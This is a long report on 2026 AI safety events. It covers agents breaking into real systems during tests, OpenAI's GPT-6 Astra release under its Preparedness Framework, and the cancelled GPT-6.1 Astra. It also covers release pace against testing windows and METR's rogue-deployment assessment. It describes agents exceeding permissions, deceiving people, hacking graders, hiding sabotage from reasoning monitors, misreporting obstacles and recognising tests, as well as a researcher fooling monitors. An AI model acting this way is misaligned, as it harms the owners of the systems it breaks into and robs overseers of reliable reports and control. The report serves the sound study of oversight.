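Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests run by an outside partner. The partner had written in its instructions that there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four cases, which dated from January. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told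 Scientific American that the various companies' incidents had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the tests.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a reason for every internet connection, is building monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. These precautions take time to set up, and evaluators who test a model before its release may have only a week or two.

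## GPT-6 Astra: a delayed release and a cancelled successor

In July 2026, the same month AISI's test went wrong, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, several weeks late because of this incident and a rating under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

### High and Critical

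OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The second version (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold would make an existing danger significantly worse, and one at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger.

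| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Hacking | automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without people, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
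| AI self-improvement | helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it against theft during development. For biology and hacking, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

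The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework specifies no safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that the company was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, about two weeks before releasing Astra.

Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. OpenAI says it relies on them because it now releases models faster. A group of senior staff reviews the test results and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory work or expert red teaming. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI generally exempts small updates unless the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly.

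Under one clause, OpenAI may lower its requirements in a field if another company releases a High or Critical system in that field without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the other company's and share information showing that they are.

The clause is defensible, because strict safeguards on one model protect few people if an equally dangerous model is available without them. But it also lets the least careful company lower the others' standards towards its own. Anthropic tried to prevent this in 2023 by leaving rivals' models out of its risk comparison. OpenAI justified Astra's release by the strength of its safeguards and did not invoke the clause.

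### From the Hugging Face incident to the release

The July incident happened during a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to build working exploits. Business Standard reports that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, got internet access that OpenAI had not meant to give them, and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI was running the agents with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure their full ability.

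The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

Astra had no part in the incident, but OpenAI paused some of Astra's training, along with other frontier training, for two weeks while it isolated its systems better and expanded monitoring. Astra's own test results came in later, and on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. It stopped any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

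Under one of the new procedures, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. The monitors include classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

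OpenAI kept a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical for hacking, the first model to get that rating. OpenAI released Astra to a limited number of organisations on 3 September and promised access to paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. At first, only a small group of testers, including the US government, could use Astra's full hacking abilities.

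OpenAI released the model about four weeks after suspecting it had a Critical ability. In that time it had to decide what safeguards such a model needs, build and test them, and judge them sufficient. Smaller-scale development continued under the stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the promise to halt depends on whether those controls met a Critical standard, and nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide that.

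Anthropic's thresholds had mostly changed the terms on which it released models, but OpenAI's also delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's new rules covered internal use as well. METR had complained that tests before release come too late to address this use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all its tool use, and alignment tests that it had to pass before staff could use it.

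### What the tests found

Astra was a large advance in general ability. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports that it scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles on which human testers averaged 48%. The table shows the main results for hacking and safety.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for known flaws (ExploitBench) | 78.5% | 100% |
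| Refusing hacking requests that use jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Trying to reach off-limits targets in a test based on the Hugging Face incident | 56% | 0% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench might partly reflect exploits in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than Sol, using far less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

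OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These results come closer to the definition of Critical than any benchmark score does, because the targets were real software and the flaws were new.

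The refusal figures make the improvement look larger than it is. According to the system card, OpenAI had attacker models write the jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so earlier models do worse on them. OpenAI did check that Astra's resistance carried over to an attacker it had not used in training.

With a refusal rate of 91.5%, a user who keeps trying may also eventually succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's separate classifiers and account monitoring should stop some of them.

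### What a test made after an incident can show

For the test behind the last row of the table, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security systems that the model had no permission to attack. It wanted to know whether a model that was stuck would go after them, as the agents in July had. Sol did so in 56% of runs and Astra never did. (The Insider gives 48% for Sol, probably from another version of the test.)

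A test like this is good at showing whether a developer has fixed a known fault, and a failure by Astra would have been alarming. But OpenAI wrote the test knowing exactly what had gone wrong, and it had trained Astra with particular attention to security restrictions and staying within the assigned task. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that Astra has no undiscovered faults.

A model can also pass every test run and still have a failure rate above zero. If it passes all of n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. That limit is about 3% after 100 runs and 0.3% after 1,000. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a company that gave its agents 54,000 tasks would see about 160 failures.

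OpenAI ran a broader test of about that size. It simulated more than 54,000 of its own ordinary programming tasks, and monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol. The drop was larger, from 56% to zero, on the test modelled on one incident. That could be because the fix worked best on situations like the one that prompted it, but the two tests count different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

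Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card. The company explained more clearly how the honeypot test relates to Astra's training and to the incident, and warned that an absence of failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also noted that the model may recognise a test and behave better because of it, which is known as evaluation awareness.

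Monitoring, which was meant to catch what the tests missed, had become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, it succeeded, and it could sometimes hide sabotage too. Astra did these things only under instruction, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. But the earlier model o3 could rarely change how it wrote its reasoning even when told to, so evaluators had less protection with Astra.

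### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI followed Astra with two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, calls this pace "breakneck". OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it would not.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at staying within what users had authorised. It carried on without asking and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

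The same model had also become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The two changes may well be connected, because a model that has learned to push past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Jain said it was hard to find the right balance, and OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

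The cancellation shows that good safety results don't automatically carry over from one version to the next. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, but less than four weeks later the company had a successor that was worse on the qualities it had praised. Testing point releases lightly would therefore be risky.

Cancelling the model also set OpenAI back less than it might seem. Customers had only just received GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and use it for later releases. thezvi welcomed the decision and argued that a company with such a fast release cycle can skip a version. Sam Altman described it as a normal decision not to ship a model that would have been bad for users. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product, so there were both safety and commercial reasons to cancel it. Those interests would conflict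 if a model were dangerous but pleasant to use.

OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, which is probably why Wikipedia's list has a row for GPT-6.1.

In the week before the cancellation, OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models after an agent used a gap in the company's network restrictions to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models involved. The harm was trivial, but the gap appeared about four weeks after OpenAI had restarted its large run under rules meant to prevent such incidents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access.

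### The release of GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasised cost. The new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

The safety results were less encouraging. According to the system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Dishonest reporting was one of the two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI had not fully solved that problem. The models also became less resistant to jailbreaks during development, so OpenAI adjusted their refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading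 monitors of its reasoning.

thezvi thinks that roughly level alignment scores amount to losing ground, since test scores become more misleading as models get better at recognising tests. This is plausible, though it is hard to check because nobody knows how the models would have scored if they hadn't recognised any.

In the system card, OpenAI rated both models Critical for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at the High threshold for AI self-improvement. At that level, the 2025 framework requires only protection against theft, but OpenAI also added monitoring and alignment checks.

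### The calls to slow down

On 12 September, nine days after Astra's release, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

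He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators such as METR permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

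Amodei did not support the 2023 call for a pause. He argues that slowing down made little sense then because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have studied these problems. That is a fair point about alignment research, but the 2023 letter also asked for shared safety rules and independent checks, which the industry could have worked on without stronger models.

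Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. Devor writes in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* that Bloomberg had reported the day before the essay appeared that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he doubted competitors would coordinate. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei.

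On 30 November, Amodei announced a more concrete step. Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. In August, the company had maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted to protect its weights and improve alignment first, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

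Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legislation instead. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI should become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

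### Objections to pacing

Critics suspected a commercial motive because Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, between the two essays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, listing it as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches concedes that this makes the delay more credible, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties.

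Releases meanwhile continued. In the 79 days between the essays, the four companies whose leaders had backed pacing released at least 12 models, or about one a week:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol
- **Google:** four Gemini 4 models
- **Anthropic:** Claude Opus 5.5, and Claude Fable 5.2 with its less restricted form, Mythos 5.2
- **SpaceXAI:** Grok 4.7

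The companies may still have been sincere, since Amodei had said that pacing would not mean a halt, and a delay in pretraining affects releases only months later. But the public had little evidence of a slowdown beyond the companies' word. Embedded evaluators could provide some, though thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that companies have so far given them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

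China is a harder problem. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Mathur puts the American lead at generally 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would shorten the lead by between an eighth and a quarter, which seems tolerable. But in his first essay Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", which is longer than the whole lead. A slowdown of that length would require China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacked chips. Amodei supports tighter controls on chip exports, but these would also make an agreement harder to reach.

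Even companies willing to slow down would need to agree on what to slow. Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which supports his argument. A limit on training compute would be easier to state, but a better model can need less compute, as GPT-5 did. For now each company uses its own definition. Anthropic, for example, decides which models advance the frontier and are therefore subject to its 14-day wait.

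## Release intervals and the time left for safety testing

One argument for slowing AI down is that laboratories release new models faster than anyone can test them. Checking this requires measuring the release interval and the testing window. The release interval is the time between a laboratory's consecutive comparable releases. The testing window is the time evaluators have with a model before its release.

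### How fast releases follow one another

OpenAI's recent pace is unusually fast only if point releases are counted. The five gaps between whole-number versions, from GPT-1 to GPT-6, were about 8, 15, 33, 29 and 13 months, so the shortest was the first.

| Main OpenAI release | Date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
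| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The average gap is 57 days, but this figure also depends on which releases are counted and how they are dated. If GPT-5.3-Codex is excluded because it is a programming model, the gaps of 56 and 28 days become one of 84. If GPT-5.6 is dated from its limited preview on 26 June, the gap of 77 days shrinks to 64. Counting only whole-number versions is no more objective, because the laboratory chooses the numbers. OpenAI reportedly intended to call GPT-4.5 GPT-5. If the model had been good enough, the gap after GPT-4 would have been under 24 months instead of 29.

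Release pace can also be measured by improvements in scores instead of model names. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this to set a realistic release rhythm for a simulation of the AI market. It took eight laboratories' scores on 20 benchmarks and measured how long each laboratory took to beat its own best score. The typical laboratory improved every 2.5 to 3.3 months, depending on the field. OpenAI had the shortest median gap (2.6 months), followed by Anthropic (2.9), xAI (3.0), Google (3.6) and Meta (4.8).

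These figures probably make laboratories look slightly faster than they are, because Dave and colleagues dropped any benchmark on which a laboratory had improved fewer than two times. They also pooled results from 2023 to 2026, so the figures can't show whether the pace has increased.

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the best score on its capabilities index over time. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after it. Only 17 models set a new record, so the uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up.

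More frequent releases can make progress look faster even if nothing else has changed. Suppose a laboratory's best internal model improves by 15 points a year. If the laboratory releases a model once a year, the public's best model is on average six months old and 7.5 points behind. If it releases one every two months, the average lag is one month, or about 1.3 points. Switching from the first schedule to the second gives the public a one-off gain of about 6 points, even though the internal model still improves by 15 points a year.

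Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for this effect by connecting record-setting models with a sloping line instead of steps. The acceleration remained. It appeared in three of the four measures, but those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

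*EdgeBench* (2026) measures how much agents improve their results during two hours of work on 18 tasks. This gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Some skills can therefore improve much faster than a general index suggests, which matters to an evaluator worried about one particular skill.

### Why releases became more frequent

The best-supported explanation for the short release intervals is that laboratories repeatedly post-train one base model. DeepSeek made R1 from V3's base model with a small fraction of the compute used to train V3. A laboratory that had to pretrain a new model for every release could hardly release one every two months.

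The timing also fits, even though Epoch AI puts the bend between March 2023 and August 2024 and OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning model until September 2024. Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet, and such lines can match a sudden jump only by bending before it. Epoch AI later got the best fit by giving reasoning models their own line. In that fit, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

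Competition gives laboratories a reason to use this ability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. In late 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 within a week. These clusters suggest that companies consider one another's launches when timing their own, although some coincidences are inevitable when everyone releases so often.

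Waiting also puts a laboratory at a commercial disadvantage. If models improve by 15 points a year, a laboratory that held every finished model for an extra six months would fall 7.5 points behind, about the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026. Its customers could then get a roughly equivalent open model for free.

A third possible cause is that AI now writes much of the laboratories' code. This can't explain much of the acceleration in 2024, because the models then were too weak. METR estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, had a time horizon of 19 minutes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that by early 2026, agents inside AI companies were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement.

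Google has given conflicting accounts of how much AI speeds up its own AI development. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google reported that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

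Faster programming shortens only part of the work. If programming took 30% of the time needed to develop a model, doing it instantly would save 30%, and the training runs and tests would take as long as before. So AI-written code is probably the smallest of the three causes so far, but also the most likely to grow.

### How long outside evaluators get

miclchen has collected what laboratories and evaluators disclose about testing windows. An AI model did most of the research, with human spot checks, so individual entries could be wrong, but those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max match METR's own reports.

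| Model | Release | Outside evaluators | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | individual experts | recruitment began about 7 months before; length of access not given |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | individual experts | about 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
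| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI, Apollo Research | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The testing windows in the table don't shrink steadily. Those for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are much longer than the rest, but they cover individual experts trying out successive versions, while the others cover organisations running a planned set of tests. OpenAI's own one-week tests of GPT-4o were separate. METR's window grew from 6 days with o1-preview to three weeks with GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. A 2026 model had the shortest window, but the disclosed cases are too few to establish a trend.

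The windows are still short in absolute terms. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is considered appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Only GPT-5's window comes close. METR got its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 working days before the release, and worked on it for three of those four weeks.

Much longer tests would still be running when newer models came out. A six-month test of GPT-5.3-Codex that began on its release date, 5 February 2026, would have ended on 5 August. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra followed four weeks later.

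Evaluators can run long tests despite frequent releases if they work on several models at once. The number of models under test equals the length of the test divided by the release interval. With six-month tests and a release every 57 days, that is about three. If evaluators had three times the staff they need to test one model at a time, OpenAI could have kept the same release interval, with each model reaching the public six months later. In practice, competition discourages waiting, and evaluators can't keep up even with short tests. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists only two evaluation reports after the one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, covering GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI alone had seven main releases in the following year.

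### What evaluators lose when time is short

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that extra time lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, repair broken tests and repeat surprising results. This reduces both false positives and false negatives, in which a dangerous ability goes unnoticed. However, the laboratory has to assign staff to help the evaluators and may have to postpone the launch.

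Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, according to the system card quoted by miclchen. It had received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, for a launch on 5 February.

When a laboratory launches a model soon after training ends, evaluators can run a long test only on an earlier checkpoint. METR did not learn which checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final until eight days before the launch, so a three-week test of that checkpoint would have delayed the launch. Evaluators have to choose between testing an earlier checkpoint for longer and testing the final model for less time.

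*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a set of questions about Taiwan, gives an unusually exact measurement of how quickly a benchmark becomes too easy. It uses questions on which the models available on 24 August 2026 scored between 47% and 75%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on its public leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best had scored 91.6%. The paper concludes that the questions stayed at the intended difficulty for about six weeks. The benchmark could still rank strong models above weak ones. But a safety test usually has to show whether a model is above or below a dangerous level of capability, so it becomes useless once every new model passes it easily.

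METR had the same problem with its time horizon. It measures a task's length mostly by paying people to do it, so a 40-hour task takes at least 40 hours of skilled work before any model can attempt it. Whenever models' time horizons double, each task in the next set takes about twice as much human time. In November 2025, METR estimated that its tasks could measure horizons of at least 10 hours, when the best OpenAI model's horizon was under three. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Less than five months later, METR could not get a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a METR staff member as saying that METR is struggling to build benchmarks fast enough.

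**Models that recognise tests.** METR (2026) observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a lot about the test environment. It takes a long time to find out whether such a model would behave differently outside a test. AISI took from late July to October 2026 to publish its main follow-up on Mythos 5's attacks on real people. That was longer than any testing window in the table, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Evaluators may need months to explain a score that a laboratory can ask them to produce within a week.

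METR's reports used to come out months after the models they covered. Its report on GPT-4o came out 12 weeks after the model. Its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 19 weeks after the model, and eight days after Anthropic released an upgraded version.

The timing of outside safety reports has improved. METR published its reports on o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day of release, and its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on the day the limited preview began. The laboratory can take the findings into account before launch, but publication on launch day leaves other outside experts no time to dispute them before the public has the model.

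### The case for frequent, gradual releases

Frequent releases also have advantages for safety, most obviously that each step is smaller. At 15 index points a year, a 57-day interval brings about 2.3 points and a 29-month interval about 36. An evaluator who knows the previous model well can concentrate on what has changed, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had already found that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it studied, so it mainly had to establish that the new model was such an improvement. It checked that the time horizon was on trend and that OpenAI had made no important changes to the design, the training incentives or what the model could access. OpenAI took a similar approach to biology in its system card, treating the model as "High" risk and keeping the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.

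*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on the same 615 questions about business problems. The average score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 80.7% for GPT-4.1, 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4. The gains shrank with each model, partly because the scores were approaching the maximum. Under stricter scoring, which counts only complete answers, the score rose from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to 47.6% for GPT-5.4.

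Small steps are also hard to measure. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0, GPT-5.1 scored 150.3 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, but the uncertainty range for GPT-5.1 runs from 148.8 to 152.0. An evaluator can't confirm that a step is small when the measurement error is larger than the step. An average can also hide a large gain in one skill or a decline in a quality such as honesty. GPT-5.5 became much better at hacking, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than a model released weeks earlier.

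Charnock and colleagues suggest testing a model more deeply when it changes more from the previous one. Evaluators would get basic access for a minor update and full access to the model's internals for a major advance. This would save a lot of effort, but someone has to judge the size of the change first. A laboratory could reduce the risk of misjudging it by running a short, broad set of tests on every release and adding slower tests when a result looks odd.

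Evaluators can also reuse their work, such as the reasoning monitor and the list of questions that METR used for GPT-5, though METR's *Progress Report* (2025) warns that extending them to more capable models will take considerable work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks better automated tests could help identify worrying models before anyone pays for more expensive tests.

Outsiders can also review a laboratory's testing method instead of repeating its tests. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss because few outside organisations had the resources to repeat its worst-case fine-tuning. Outside reviewers examined the procedure over several weeks, and OpenAI changed it in response. A laboratory can use a reviewed method on its next model without waiting for another review, but the reviewers then have to trust that it followed the method.

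Repeating everything after every release may be wasteful outside safety testing too. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), about research papers that study AI models, calls a full rerun "costly, disruptive and often unnecessary". It proposes that researchers record exactly which version they tested, list the newer releases when the paper is accepted, and repeat the work when the conclusion is both important and likely to change. Safety evaluators could apply the same rule. A finding that a model can't do something goes out of date quickly, because the next model may be able to do it, but a finding that a certain kind of test is easy to cheat on lasts longer.

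The strongest argument for gradual deployment is that no realistic test before release will find rare failures. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of catching it. A preview in which selected customers give the model 100,000 tasks has a 63% chance, and a service that handles ten million tasks a day would produce about 100 cases on the first day. Releasing the model to a few users first therefore greatly improves the chance of finding such a failure, while lengthening the testing window from one week to four improves it little.

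OpenAI followed this pattern with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its own safeguards. It gave a small group of trusted partners access to the model on 26 June and released it generally on 9 July. The preview was partly a precaution, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the US government had also asked for it.

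Gradual deployment works only if someone notices the failure, the first failure is tolerable, and the laboratory can withdraw the model. It therefore works better for rude answers and broken code than for a chemist who quietly gets help with a weapon, and a laboratory can't withdraw a model after releasing its weights. A 13-day preview is also too short to study an unexpected result in depth. For these reasons, gradual deployment complements tests for catastrophic abilities but can't replace them.

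### Assessing laboratories instead of releases

In a gradual deployment, a laboratory's own staff use the model before the first outsider gets it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, so an outside test in the last of those weeks would have come after at least five weeks of internal use. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* therefore asks laboratories to disclose dangerous abilities even in models they haven't released, and to protect whistleblowers.

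METR now tries not to tie its work to model release dates. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans for assessments based on tests of the most advanced models, real-world effects, forecasts, and information from the companies. In May 2026 METR published the first of these assessments, the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they used them.

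METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR split this into three parts:

- **Ability:** METR used benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems.
- **Motive:** it studied incidents that companies had reported, publicly or in private. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or seem to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something extreme to gain lasting power.
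- **Opportunity:** a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, and current models have to write out their reasoning for tasks this hard.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to become substantially less certain within months.

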